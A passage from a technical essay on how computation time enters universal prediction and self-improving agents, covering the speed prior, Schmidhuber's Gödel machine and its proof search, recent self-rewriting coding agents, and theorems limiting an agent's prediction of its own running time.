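*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) uses nearly the same expression to penalize the solver's own work. It considers tasks whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a proof. A solver can try candidate programs at random, drawing each with a probability proportional to its prior weight divided by its running time. Finding a program with prior weight *w* and running time *T* then takes *T*/*w* steps on average, including failed attempts. If the solver drew candidates by prior weight alone, the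 expected search time could be infinite, because a few extremely slow programs would dominate the average.

If A and B were candidate solutions, the expected search would take about 1 billion steps for A and 33 billion for B, the same 31 to 1 ratio as under the variant. This ratio compares the solver's work in the two cases, whereas the ratio under the speed prior compares the probabilities of two descriptions of the world.

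Achille and Soatto argue that learning is worthwhile only when the solver's time is penalized, because without a penalty the solver can find any checkable answer by brute force. Each bit of relevant information in the past data can halve the search time, so ten bits can make the search about a thousand times faster. However, drawing candidates with exactly the right probabilities takes a great deal of computation, as Filan and colleagues' results imply. Achille and Soatto therefore suggest training a model to estimate how likely a candidate is to succeed and how long it will take.

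The task in this theory does not change during the search, so the theory still penalizes the solver's computation time rather than modelling it as an event. Achille and Soatto let the user decide how much time is worth spending in each situation. In the example of the door that locks at tick 500, the user would have to know the deadline.

### Whether a cheap world could contain the predictor

The machine that runs the predictor might be part of the world that generates the data. Filan and colleagues' theorems do not address this case, so what follows is an inference from them. It assumes that a single program computes the whole world, that the data depend on the predictor's output, and that the only way to get this output is to carry out the predictor's computation.

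Under these assumptions, every tick of the predictor adds at least one step to the world's running time, which lowers the world's weight but never to zero. For example, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that a predictor stopped after a fixed time is itself a computable hypothesis. Its program is the predictor's code plus a short addition that sets the time limit. The universal prior penalizes this hypothesis only for the length of its program, while a speed prior also penalizes it for every step it runs before stopping.

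However, the guarantee may be worthless if the world computes slowly enough. If a world takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to produce *n* bits, the bound on errors is ℓ(*p*) + *n*, which is more than the number of guesses. If it takes 2<sup>*n*/10</sup> steps, the bound still allows an error in one guess out of ten, however long the predictor learns. A world that runs the predictor and always does the opposite must take exponential time, and there the predictor is wrong every time. In other worlds, the predictions may still be good even when the bound is useless.

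A world can also contain the predictor while requiring only a moderate amount of computation. Suppose a computer in the world uses Schmidhuber's prior to predict the digits of π and shows its guesses on a screen. The digits are computable in polynomial time, so the guesses are too, and the world as a whole can remain in the class that the guarantee covers. If the assumption about shortcuts fails, the world may require even less computation. For instance, once the computer always guesses correctly, a program can reproduce the screen's contents by calculating π directly, without simulating the predictor. The speed prior includes every program that outputs the right data, so it counts the steps of these shorter computations too.

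Schmidhuber notes that an observer inside a computed universe could run FAST to simulate all possible universes, including the observer's own. If that universe is fast to compute, the simulation is slower only by a constant factor, but the factor is large enough to prevent the observer from predicting the next moment this way. For example, if the universe's program is 20 bits long, FAST spends roughly a millionth of its time on it. After the universe has run for *T* steps, the simulation has completed at most about *T*/1,000,000 of them. This argument applies only to FAST, and other methods of self-prediction have their own limits.

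### Planning with a speed prior

In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber describes an agent called AIS, which uses a speed prior in place of the universal prior in AIXI's formula. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities if the speed prior gives every possible history at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. As with AIXI, correctly predicting the results of the actions it takes does not guarantee that those actions are good.

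The speed prior's main advantage is computability. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* presents it as a way to scale the universal approach down to something computable. With a finite horizon, AIS can calculate the expected reward of every plan to any desired accuracy in finite, though usually enormous, time.

The agent may also behave differently. In the first section's example, program A rewarded only going left, program B gave a larger reward for going right, and trying right was worthwhile if more than four cycles remained. If A needs ten steps per percept and B needs a million, the variant raises the odds of A over B from 4:1 to 400,000:1. The agent should then try right only if more than 400,000 cycles remain. If B is the true environment, an agent with fewer cycles left never discovers the larger reward.

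*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) compares how likely further progress is under three priors when a learner has gone some time without finding a shorter description of its data. The speed prior gives the lowest probability, almost zero, so an agent that relies on it has little reason to keep looking for a short but slow explanation.

A less obvious effect arises if an action makes the world itself compute more. Suppose the agent knows which program runs its world. One button gives a reward of 1 and leaves the world's total running time at 1,000 steps. Another gives a reward of 100 but starts a large simulation, which raises the total to a million. AIXI's formula multiplies each reward by the weight of the history that leads to it. The variant gives the second history a thousandth of the first one's weight, so the reward of 100 counts as 0.1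 relative to the reward of 1, and the agent presses the first button. Rescaling the probabilities after every percept would remove this penalty on the world's computing time.

The speed prior doesn't penalize AIS for its own computing time. AIS still has to consider every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon, and the prior doesn't shorten that search. In Hutter's code-breaking task, an environment program needs very few steps to choose two primes, multiply them and later check the agent's answer, so the speed prior makes this environment quite probable. The agent has to factor the number, but the prior doesn't count the time this takes.

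The door is a similar case. The environment program needs little time to check an answer to the puzzle, and the speed prior does not penalize the time AIS needs to find the answer. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which may use the speed prior as one of its axioms, also has axioms about how long its own computation takes.

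## The Gödel machine: axioms about its own hardware and proof search

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber proposed it in 2003 and named it after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. Like AIXItl, it relies on proofs about programs. AIXItl finishes its proof search before its first cycle, but the Gödel machine searches while it acts, so the search takes up time it could have used to collect reward.

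### One clock for machine and environment

The initial software consists of a solver and a proof searcher. The solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing method, even AIXItl. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that it is an improvement. Both run on the same hardware, so a tick used by one is unavailable to the other.

At every tick, the hardware carries out one elementary operation. Schmidhuber writes *s*(*t*) for the contents of the machine's memory at tick *t* and *Env*(*t*) for the state of the environment. A fixed function *F*, which describes the hardware, determines the next memory state:

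$$s(t)=F(s(t-1),\,Env(t-1))$$

The machine and its environment move to their next states at the same tick, and neither pauses for the other. The environment's next state may depend on what the machine has output so far.

Three variables in memory link the machine to its surroundings:

- The variable *time* holds the number of the current tick. The hardware increases it by one at every tick, and programs can read it but not change it.
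- The variable *y* holds the output. It always has some value, initially 0, and the environment can respond to it at any tick.
- The variable *x* holds the latest input. It changes only after a program has requested new input.

While the machine computes, its last output stays in effect, much like the default action in the construction with one-tick cycles. Under the rule for *x*, the world can change without the machine detecting it. In the door example, *x* could still show the puzzle long after the door has locked, unless the program requests a new input.

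The machine's goal at any moment is typically to maximize the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of its life:

$$u(s,Env)=E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\;s,Env\right]$$

Here *r*(*τ*) is the reward at tick *τ*, *T* is the last tick of the machine's life, and *μ* is the environment's probability distribution, which may be unknown. The sum begins at the current value of the clock, so the machine cannot recover a reward it missed while searching. The machine's actions can change *T*. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot needs at least a litre of petrol per hour and dies when its tank is empty. The tank drains while the robot's computer looks for proofs, unlike the battery in Hutter's example, which can drain only between cycles.

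### Six kinds of axiom

The proof searcher can reason about all this because the initial software contains axioms of six kinds:

- Hardware axioms describe how each operation changes the memory. For example, one of them may say that the instruction pointer, which marks the current place in the program, increases by one at each tick unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- Reward axioms assign values to inputs and costs to outputs and to the hardware's instructions. Schmidhuber's example adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
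- Environment axioms restrict how the environment can respond. They may allow every computable distribution, assume the speed prior, or describe a fully predictable world.
- Uncertainty axioms contain the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and the manipulation of strings. With them, the machine can prove, for instance, that a certain input will arrive within 15,597 ticks with a probability above 0.998.
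- Initial state axioms list the contents of the memory at tick 1, including the initial software.
- Utility axioms state the overall goal, such as the formula above.

Software can contain a complete description of itself. Schmidhuber points out that the apparent circularity is no fundamental problem, because a program can include a part that prints the whole program.

Computing time can enter these axioms in two ways. The reward axioms can include a penalty for each instruction. Even without this penalty, the hardware axioms imply that a longer calculation ends at a later tick, and the environment axioms describe what may have happened by then. These axioms therefore model the delay itself, so the designer doesn't have to translate a deadline into a penalty. The designer still has to supply axioms from which the machine can derive the deadline, or at least its probability.

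The machine can rewrite its axioms and utility function if it proves that the change is an improvement according to the old ones. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a self-improving program that keeps the same six kinds of axiom but treats the axioms and utility function as read-only data. It presents a proof that this program is equivalent to the Gödel machine and inherits its optimality guarantee.

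### Searching and reading while the clock runs

The searcher tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, instead of going through proofs in order of length, because a short program can produce a long proof. The search works in phases, as FAST does for the speed prior, but a technique's initial probability, rather than its length, determines how much time it gets in each phase. After each run, the searcher erases the technique's temporary results.

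A technique with probability 2<sup>−20</sup> that needs 1,000 steps to produce a useful proof first gets enough time in phase 30, like the 20-bit program A in the speed prior example. The phases up to and including phase 30 take at most about 2 billion steps in total, plus the time for erasing. The search is optimal up to a constant factor, but here the constant is in the millions. Schmidhuber accepts this for the initial searcher because the machine can later replace it with a better one.

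A proof technique can add an axiom to its proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or turn part of the machine's current memory into a theorem. The last option saves work, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs. It also lets proofs use inputs from the environment.

Reading the memory takes time, however, and its contents may change in the meantime. In Schmidhuber's example, a technique requests bits 6 to 9 of the memory at tick 7,770,000. The resulting theorem states that these bits were 1001 at tick 7,775,555, which is when the statement is known to be true. The machine needed the 5,555 ticks in between to check whether the bits were readable and to read the clock, which keeps advancing while it is being read.

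The Gödel machine cannot directly read some parts of its own memory, such as the instruction pointer, which changes many times while a program tries to read it. A fixed routine therefore first checks whether reading a part of memory would change it, and if so, adds no theorem. The machine may still be able to calculate where the pointer was at a given tick by analysing the code. Schmidhuber compares these limits to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

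### The target theorem

The search succeeds when it proves a target theorem. This is a statement about a particular future tick *t*<sub>1</sub> and a particular program, *switchprog*, that would carry out the rewrite. A single bit in memory, the switchbit, determines whether *switchprog* takes over at that tick. The target theorem says that the machine's utility is higher if the bit is 1:

$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(\mathit{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)]\;>\;u[s(t_1)\oplus(\mathit{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)]$$

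The symbol ⊕ means that the memory is as it would be at *t*<sub>1</sub>, except that the switchbit has the value shown. If the bit is 0, the current software continues, including its proof search.

A proof of this kind can be found too late to use. After the searcher finds one, a routine called check() reads the clock and determines whether enough time remains to set the switchbit before *t*<sub>1</sub>. If so, it sets the bit, waits until *t*<sub>1</sub> has passed and hands control to *switchprog*. Otherwise it does nothing, and the machine needs a new proof for a later tick. Suppose checking and setting the bit take 5,000 ticks and *t*<sub>1</sub> is 8,000,000. A proof completed at tick 7,990,000 leads to the rewrite, but the same proof completed at tick 7,999,000 is too late. A good proof technique therefore allows a margin, but too large a margin delays the improvement.

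### What the optimality theorem says

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is that, if the axioms are consistent, every time the machine rewrites itself in this way, starting *switchprog* now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative later. He also describes a relaxed version in which the rewrite only has to be at least as good.

The proof is short. With the switchbit at 0, the machine keeps searching, so the right-hand side of the target theorem includes the value of every rewrite that the searcher might still find. If one of these were worth waiting for, the target theorem would be false, and no sound proof of it could exist.

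To see how search time counts, suppose a machine has a million ticks left and earns 1 unit of reward per 100 ticks. It has found rewrite A, which would earn 2 units per 100 ticks and stop the search, for a total of 20,000. If it kept searching, it would find rewrite B, which would earn 2.4 units per 100 ticks. If finding B takes 200,000 ticks, waiting yields 2,000 + 19,200 = 21,200, so the target theorem for A is false. If it takes 400,000 ticks, waiting yields only 4,000 + 14,400 = 18,400, and the machine should switch to A at once. A version of A that kept the search running might be better still, because it could earn 2 units per 100 ticks until it found B and then switch.

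The same reasoning covers later rewrites by the new software, because their effects are part of its expected reward. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine doesn't need separate levels for learning how to learn and for improving that process.

### What it leaves open

The optimality theorem applies only once the machine has proved a target theorem. If it never does, it runs its initial software for its whole life, with no guarantee that this software is good. Schmidhuber accepts that one can construct environments in which no target theorem is provable. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) also lists Rice's theorem among the limits. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given nontrivial property of input and output. Schmidhuber argues that this result concerns infinite classes of functions, while a machine with a limited life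 faces a limited number of events.

He also argues that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans cannot do much either. I don't find this a convincing defence of the design, since people often adopt improvements they have tested but could not prove useful.

Even when the machine rewrites itself, the theorem shows only that the rewrite is better than continuing with the present software. In the example above, A might be the best choice because the searcher is too slow to find B in time. A machine with a faster searcher would do better, but both could satisfy the theorem. "Globally optimal" therefore means optimal relative to the initial searcher and the time already spent. The theorem does not rank the initial program against other programs that could run on the hardware.

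The guarantee also depends on the axioms. The theorem assumes they are consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite is useful. But consistent axioms can still be false. If they imply that the door locks at tick 1,000 when it actually locks at tick 500, the machine may correctly derive that it should think for 800 ticks, and then act too late. Schmidhuber notes that physical hardware makes errors, and suggests axioms that describe its behaviour only with certain probabilities. These axioms are more realistic, but the probabilities could also be wrong.

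### The shop and the door

Schmidhuber illustrates a decision under time pressure with an agent whose fridge is empty at 8.00 pm. The shops close at 8.30, and the agent will go hungry if it does not leave soon. It has no time to find the best route, so it should immediately make a small rewrite that sends it out to buy food and leaves the details of the route for later. He expects it to be easier to prove that such a limited change is beneficial than to prove the same of a complete rewrite, and he uses the relaxed target theorem here.

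If the walk takes 20 minutes, the agent has to leave by 8.10, so *t*<sub>1</sub> can be no later than that. The environment axioms include the closing time, the clock shows how much time remains, and the hardware axioms specify how long a calculation takes. AIXItl has no counterpart to this reasoning. But the theorem does not guarantee that the searcher will find the proof by 8.10, and if it doesn't, the agent stays at home without food.

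The door that locks at tick 500 makes the cost of the search explicit. Suppose the solver and the searcher take turns, so the solver gets every other tick, and the solver is set to think for 800 ticks before it answers. It would answer at tick 1,600, which is too late for either version of the door. Now suppose the searcher finds a rewrite that stops the search, gives all remaining ticks to the puzzle and answers at tick 500. If the switch happens at tick *t*<sub>1</sub>, the solver has thought for *t*<sub>1</sub>/2 ticks before it and 500 − *t*<sub>1</sub> ticks after it. The chance of success is therefore

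$$0.2+\frac{500-t_1/2}{1000}=0.7-\frac{t_1}{2000}$$

A switch at tick 100 gives a success probability of 0.65, and a switch at tick 400 gives 0.5. Assuming no program can solve the puzzle faster, further proof search can only lower the chance of success, so each switch is optimal in the theorem's sense. Yet a simple program that always works on the puzzle for 500 ticks succeeds with probability 0.7, because it spends no time searching for proofs.

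In practice, the machine would be unlikely to find a proof in time. In Schmidhuber's example, reading four bits of memory alone takes 5,555 ticks, more than ten times as long as the door stays open. Without a proof in time, the machine keeps its initial software and is certain to fail. This failure does not contradict the theorem.

A long life changes this. If a machine lives for 10 billion ticks and meets a new door every 1,000 ticks, it meets 10 million doors. Suppose finding the rewrite takes 2 billion ticks, as in the earlier calculation, and the machine opens no doors until then. It can then spend the first 500 ticks at each door on the puzzle, so it opens about 70% of the remaining 8 million, or 5.6 million. The simple program opens about 7 million. The Gödel machine's advantage is that its builders didn't need to know the right thinking time.

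Schmidhuber imagines an even longer investment. A machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it should spend 10 of them building faster hardware. If reward is proportional to speed and the machine earns nothing while it builds, the new hardware has to be more than 11% faster to be worth it. (Whether the machine can foresee damage to its hardware from outside is a separate matter, which depends on what the axioms say about the environment.)

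### Proving that more search is not worthwhile

To prove a target theorem, the machine must show that the rewrite achieves at least a certain utility and that continuing the search achieves less. The second part is usually harder to prove because it depends on search results the machine does not yet have.

Rewrite A earns 20,000 units over the remaining million ticks. If the environment allowed up to 10 units per 100 ticks and the searcher found a perfect rewrite at the next tick, continuing the search would earn almost 100,000. To prove that A is better, the machine has to rule out finding a perfect rewrite for nearly 889,000 ticks, since finding one within that time would still bring the total above 20,000. In general, the obvious way to predict what the searcher will find is to run its search, which takes just as long.

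A deadline makes the estimate easier, because once the shop has closed, nothing the search finds can earn the reward for an evening meal. The door example was simple because the formula for the chance of success covered every program. Without such a formula, the machine would have to show that the search is not about to find a better way to solve the puzzle.

Another way is to keep the search running after the rewrite. Schmidhuber notes that a proof only has to determine which of the two utilities is higher, without calculating either. For example, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worth the short time needed to install it. The idea is that the new searcher finds whatever the old one would have found, but sooner, so the unknown results appear on both sides of the comparison.

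Proof techniques can read the memory, so the same technique may produce a different proof if it starts earlier or if the code has changed. A rewrite also changes the standard for accepting the next one, which must improve on the new software. A complete proof would have to show that these differences don't cancel the rewrite's gain. That may be feasible for a faster subroutine, but it gets harder the more the rewrite changes the search.

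### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A further obstacle arises when the new software contains a proof searcher that will make rewrites of its own. These later rewrites affect the value of switching, so the machine has to predict whether they will be good. The natural argument runs as follows:

1. The new searcher will carry out a rewrite only if it has proved that the rewrite is useful.
2. Everything it proves from these axioms is true.
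3. Its rewrites will therefore be useful.

The machine can establish step 1 by analysing the code, but not step 2 in general. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a formal system containing enough arithmetic can prove "if *S* is provable in this system, then *S* is true", it can already prove *S*. A system that could prove this implication for every statement would therefore also prove false ones such as 0 = 1, making it inconsistent. So a consistent machine cannot prove in general that a successor with the same axioms proves only true theorems. It can still justify a particular rewrite by proving directly that the rewrite is useful, but then it must first find the proofs that the better searcher was meant to find.

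Schmidhuber answers a related question, whether a later rewrite could be destructive, by saying that the machine makes the first rewrite only if it is provably useful for all the future ones it leads to. This correctly describes what a proof must establish, but does not explain how the machine could obtain one despite Löb's theorem.

A Gödel machine could avoid the problem of trusting its successor by giving it weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But each successor would then need weaker axioms than the one before. For small changes, the machine may be able to avoid the problem by comparing the old and new proof searchers. Both use the same axioms, so if the machine can prove that they will make the same rewrites, it does not need to prove that those rewrites are good. Schmidhuber also remarks that probabilistic statements avoid some consistency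 problems, since a prediction with a probability below 1 need not cause a contradiction when it fails. He does not show that this solves the problem of trusting a successor.

In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink, who worked on an implementation in Schmidhuber's group, still counted Löb's theorem among the possible theoretical hurdles. He referred to work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on agents that build successors. MIRI was collaborating with him at the time.

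### A scheduler and a virtual machine

In their implementation work, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber added a third component, a scheduler, which divides the computer's time between the solver and the searcher. The searcher can read and rewrite the scheduler's code as well. Changing this division of time is one of the simplest improvements Schmidhuber considers. In the door example, where solver and searcher took turns, giving the solver every tick would double its thinking time.

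The programs run on Sleight, a virtual machine that Steunebrink built. It lets running code inspect and change its own variables and its call stack, the record of which procedures are in progress. A process can disable itself this way, but it cannot crash the virtual machine.

Steunebrink emphasizes that self-inspection happens at a certain time and takes time. He imagines a machine that may examine and adjust itself every night at 2:00 am. It can change anything, but it cannot choose when. Sleight therefore divides all computation into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two. On an average desktop computer, this gave about 50 million opportunities to interrupt per second.

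By default, Sleight pauses a process while another inspects it, so its memory doesn't change during the inspection. A process can also inspect itself while it runs, but then each inspection changes the memory it is reading. Pausing avoids this problem, but the environment keeps running, so the solver loses the time the inspection takes.

In 2013, Steunebrink thought the problem of letting a system inspect itself at any time was solved. He was still working on describing the system's own rules in a form it could reason about, and he wanted to find out how well existing theorem provers would handle running code that included the prover itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible Gödel machine remained elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived. Systems built with these agents rewrite their own code but do not prove that the rewrites are useful.

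### Tests instead of proofs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with an experiment. The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and the Python code that determines how the agent works. The agent examines its record on a set of programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new version and archives it if it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen. Versions with higher scores or few children are more likely to become the next parent.

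After 80 rounds, the share of solved tasks had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A machine that accepted only immediate gains would have discarded them. The original Gödel machine could accept a temporary loss, but only with a proof that it would lead to a net gain later.

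The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and access to the language models was expensive. With two rounds running in parallel, each new version took about eight hours, including its tests. An agent's score is the proportion of tasks it solves, so neither the time nor the expense lowers it. The number of rounds and the strict time limit on each execution are set externally. The rules for managing the archive and choosing parents are also fixed, so the system cannot decide to spend less time on self-modification. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the modification procedure.

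Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026; preprint October 2025), including Schmidhuber, came closer to the original theory in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They found that an agent's own test score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so their system pools the results of each agent and all its descendants, a group they call a clade. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 2 of 20, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 14 of 20. A scores higher on its own, but B's clade has passed 60% of its tests and A's only 27%, so the system is more likely to modify B next.

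Wang and colleagues proved that knowing the exact expected quality of the best agent a clade will eventually contain is enough to make the decisions of a Gödel machine. The result rests on assumptions that remove most of the original time pressure. Only the final agent's performance counts, and the tests can be repeated under the same conditions. Proofs use none of the budget, and each self-modification uses exactly one unit. They point out that the original theory instead gives the machine a single life and counts the time that proof search takes away from collecting reward. Their theorem therefore applies to a Gödel machine with an external budget, in an environment that does not move on while the machine searches for proofs.

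In experiments, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored higher on SWE-bench than earlier systems while using 2.38 times fewer processor hours. It saves time by testing agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a poor one early, and by creating a new agent only when *N*<sup>*α*</sup> is at least the number of agents so far, where *N* is the number of tests and *α* is between 0 and 1. If *α* is 0.6, for example, 200 tests allow for about 24 agents.

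*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this method of choosing agents but changed how they rewrite themselves. An agent can compare its attempts at several tasks, or compare its failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. The new system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine were each given 200 tests and 24 self-modifications. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the new method improved the agents from 68.3% to 78.3% in 96 hours, and the old one improved them to 73.3% in 93 hours, both on eight high-end graphics processors. On Polyglot, the new method reached 93.2% in 40 hours and the old one 77.9% in 44. Liu and colleagues warn that cost limited the number of independent runs, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

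Scores from separate papers are not directly comparable because the papers use different language models, as *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes for the Darwin and Huxley systems. Running times may also depend on how well a method uses parallel hardware. *Gödel Forest* (2026) reports that its search, which explores several trees of attempts at once, finished sooner than a single agent on five of six benchmarks, cutting the time on one of them from 14.2 to 11 hours.

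A test on a few dozen tasks can also favour a worse agent by luck. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the probability that a system ever accepts a rewrite that doesn't improve it. If the limit is 5%, one of their schedules allows an error probability of 2.5% for the first candidate, 0.8% for the second, and less for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. By their formula, about 8,100 paired tests are enough for an 80% chance of accepting a first candidate that is 5 percentage points better. A tenth candidate with the same advantage needs about 13,100.

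These tests establish only that the new version is better than the current one on a chosen measure. Wu and colleagues say that the tests do not compare it with everything further search might find, which a target theorem has to do. This avoids the difficult upper bound but gives a weaker guarantee. The system must also be unable to change the code that runs the tests, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite its own proof searcher. Wu and colleagues count tests separately from utility, but they say a full accounting would include both missed opportunities for improvement and the work of building and testing candidates.

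Such a system can still learn about deadlines within a task from a benchmark. If each task were to get through a door that locks at tick 500, an agent that thinks for 800 ticks would score zero, and a version that answers in time would soon have more descendants. Selection would therefore penalize thinking too long at the door, without any axioms about hardware. It would not penalize the days the system spends producing and testing new versions, because every test begins with a new door.

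## What an agent can know in advance about its own running time

The Gödel machine can time its rewrites only if it has information about how long its own routines take. Several theorems about computation limit how much of this information it can have, but less than people often conclude.

An agent can sometimes know its running time exactly. Suppose a program takes one tick to set a counter to 199, repeats a four-tick loop until the counter reaches zero, and then takes three ticks to output its answer. It runs for 1 + 199 × 4 + 3 = 800 ticks, which anyone can work out from the code without running it. If the counter uses two of the four ticks in each pass through the loop, only two are left for the puzzle at the door. A hardware timer would free the ticks used by the counter.

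The program can also do this calculation itself. Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem implies that for any procedure that takes a program's code as input, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own code. A program can therefore obtain its own code, add up the ticks and output a prediction that it will stop at tick 800. If it finishes early, it can wait until tick 800 so that the prediction is correct. Since some programs can predict their own running time exactly, any limit on such prediction depends on a further assumption.

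### No method works for every program

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can solve it. For running times, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose a procedure gives the correct running time of every program, with the answer "never" for programs that run forever.
2. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that applies this procedure to its own code and then does the opposite. If the answer is a number, it runs forever. If the answer is "never", it stops.
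3. Either way, the procedure is wrong about this program.

Therefore, no such procedure exists.

The argument depends on the word "every" in the first premise. If a program contains only loops whose number of passes is fixed before they start, one can calculate an upper limit on its running time from the code. A designer who builds the agent from such programs gives up some computations but knows that the agent will stop.

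The theorem also leaves open what one can find out about a single program. A deadline makes it easier to determine whether a program stops, because one can find out whether it stops within 500 ticks by running it for 500 ticks. But an agent that has to get through a door before it locks at tick 500 needs the answer before then.

### Some predictions take as long as the computation

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. It states that machines can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. For example, some problems can be solved in *n*² steps but not in *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. The same method of proof limits how fast a general predictor can be:

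1. Suppose a procedure predicts, for every program, whether it will answer "yes" within *T* ticks, and the procedure itself always finishes within *T* ticks.
2. Then some program can run this procedure on itself and give the opposite answer, also within *T* ticks.
3. The procedure's prediction for this program is wrong.

Therefore, a procedure that predicts all such programs correctly must sometimes take longer than *T* ticks. (A rigorous version also has to allow for the few ticks it takes to reverse the answer.)

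The contradiction arises only because the predictor is fast enough for the program in step 2 to run it within the limit. A slower predictor can be right about all these programs. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, notes that time of order *T*² is enough to compute the reversed answers. Ignoring constant factors, a computer with 250,000 ticks could therefore predict every program limited to 500 ticks, but no program with that limit could. The predictor is too slow to belong to the class it predicts, as with the speed prior.

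The theorem concerns the worst case, and many computations have shortcuts. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to a million needs at least a million steps, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the result almost immediately. Running time can also be much easier to predict than output. The program with the counter takes 800 ticks whatever the puzzle, although its answer may be hard to predict.

Stephen Wolfram has suggested that many natural processes, perhaps including human thought, are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut for computing their outcome. Krumm and Müller (2021) point out in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that he gave examples but no exact definition. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed one, under which a function is irreducible if every efficient way to compute its *n*th value also computes essentially all the earlier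 ones. It is unclear how many functions satisfy this definition, so the theorem guarantees that some computations are hard to predict, but not that an agent's own computation is one of them.

### Doing the opposite of the forecast

An agent can also defeat a forecast by reacting to it, and it doesn't have to be perverse to do so. Suppose a separate computer predicts whether the agent will answer before the door locks at tick 500. If the forecast is "in time", the agent relaxes and thinks for 800 ticks to be certain of its answer. If the forecast is "late", it hurries and answers at tick 400. The argument is then:

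1. The computer announces either "in time" or "late" at tick 100.
2. The agent receives the announcement before it decides when to stop.
3. After "in time", it answers at tick 800. After "late", it answers at tick 400.

The announcement is therefore false in both cases. The reassuring forecast makes the agent fail, while the false alarm gives it a 0.6 chance of success.

The second premise is essential. If the computer announces "late" and also records a private prediction that the agent will answer at tick 400, the private prediction is correct. The agent's running time is perfectly predictable, but no announcement of it can be true. If the agent instead answered at tick 500 after either forecast, announcing "in time" would be correct.

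*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* argues that determinism alone doesn't prevent a system from acting against predictions of its behaviour. Takács goes further and concludes from the paradox that an agent cannot predict itself. This is too strong as a claim about all agents, since the program with the counter predicts itself correctly.

The agent might also work out the forecast for itself. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven imagined a person who wants above all to avoid being predicted, and who repeats the predictor's calculation and then does something other than what it predicts. Scriven concluded that such a choice is unpredictable in principle, however much the predictor knows and however well it calculates.

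Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, showed that this argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the person can both finish their calculations, although each calculation depends on how much the other calculates. In the simplest case, each has to simulate the other completely, which takes at least one tick more than the other uses. If the predictor uses *p* ticks and the person uses *q*, then *p* ≥ *q* + 1 and *q* ≥ *p* + 1, which is impossible. If the predictor has enough time to finish, the person runs out of time before learning the prediction, and the prediction can be correct. If the person has more time, the predictor can't finish and has to guess.

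Lewis and Richardson accept that for any given predictor, some possible person could escape prediction, but Scriven needed a single person who could escape every predictor. Lewis and Richardson also consider a person who can calculate for as long as necessary. If the predictor can do the same, and the two can't both finish, neither ever stops. They reject endless calculation as impossible even in principle, and a door that locks at tick 500 leaves no time for it.

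The agent at the door can avoid the problem by choosing its stopping time without relying on its forecast. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses the related worry that agents who assign probabilities to their own actions might treat an action's high probability as a reason to take it. The decision theorist James Joyce replies that such reasoning is always fallacious, but that the probabilities are harmless as long as an action's probability is not used to calculate its expected utility. At the door, stopping at tick 500 is worth 0.7 and stopping at tick 800 is worth nothing, whatever the forecast. An agent that compares only these values stops at tick 500, and a forecast that it will do so is correct.

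### Forecasting takes time too

If the agent makes the forecast on its own machine, the forecast delays the answer. An attempt to make it by simulation fails for the following reason:

1. The agent spends *f* ticks on a forecast of when it will answer, and then works on the puzzle for *w* ticks, where *w* is at least 1.
2. It makes the forecast by simulating its whole run, from the first tick to the answer.
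3. Simulating a tick takes at least one tick.
4. The whole run takes *f* + *w* ticks, so the forecast takes at least that long, and *f* ≥ *f* + *w*.

This is impossible, so the agent cannot forecast its whole run in this way.

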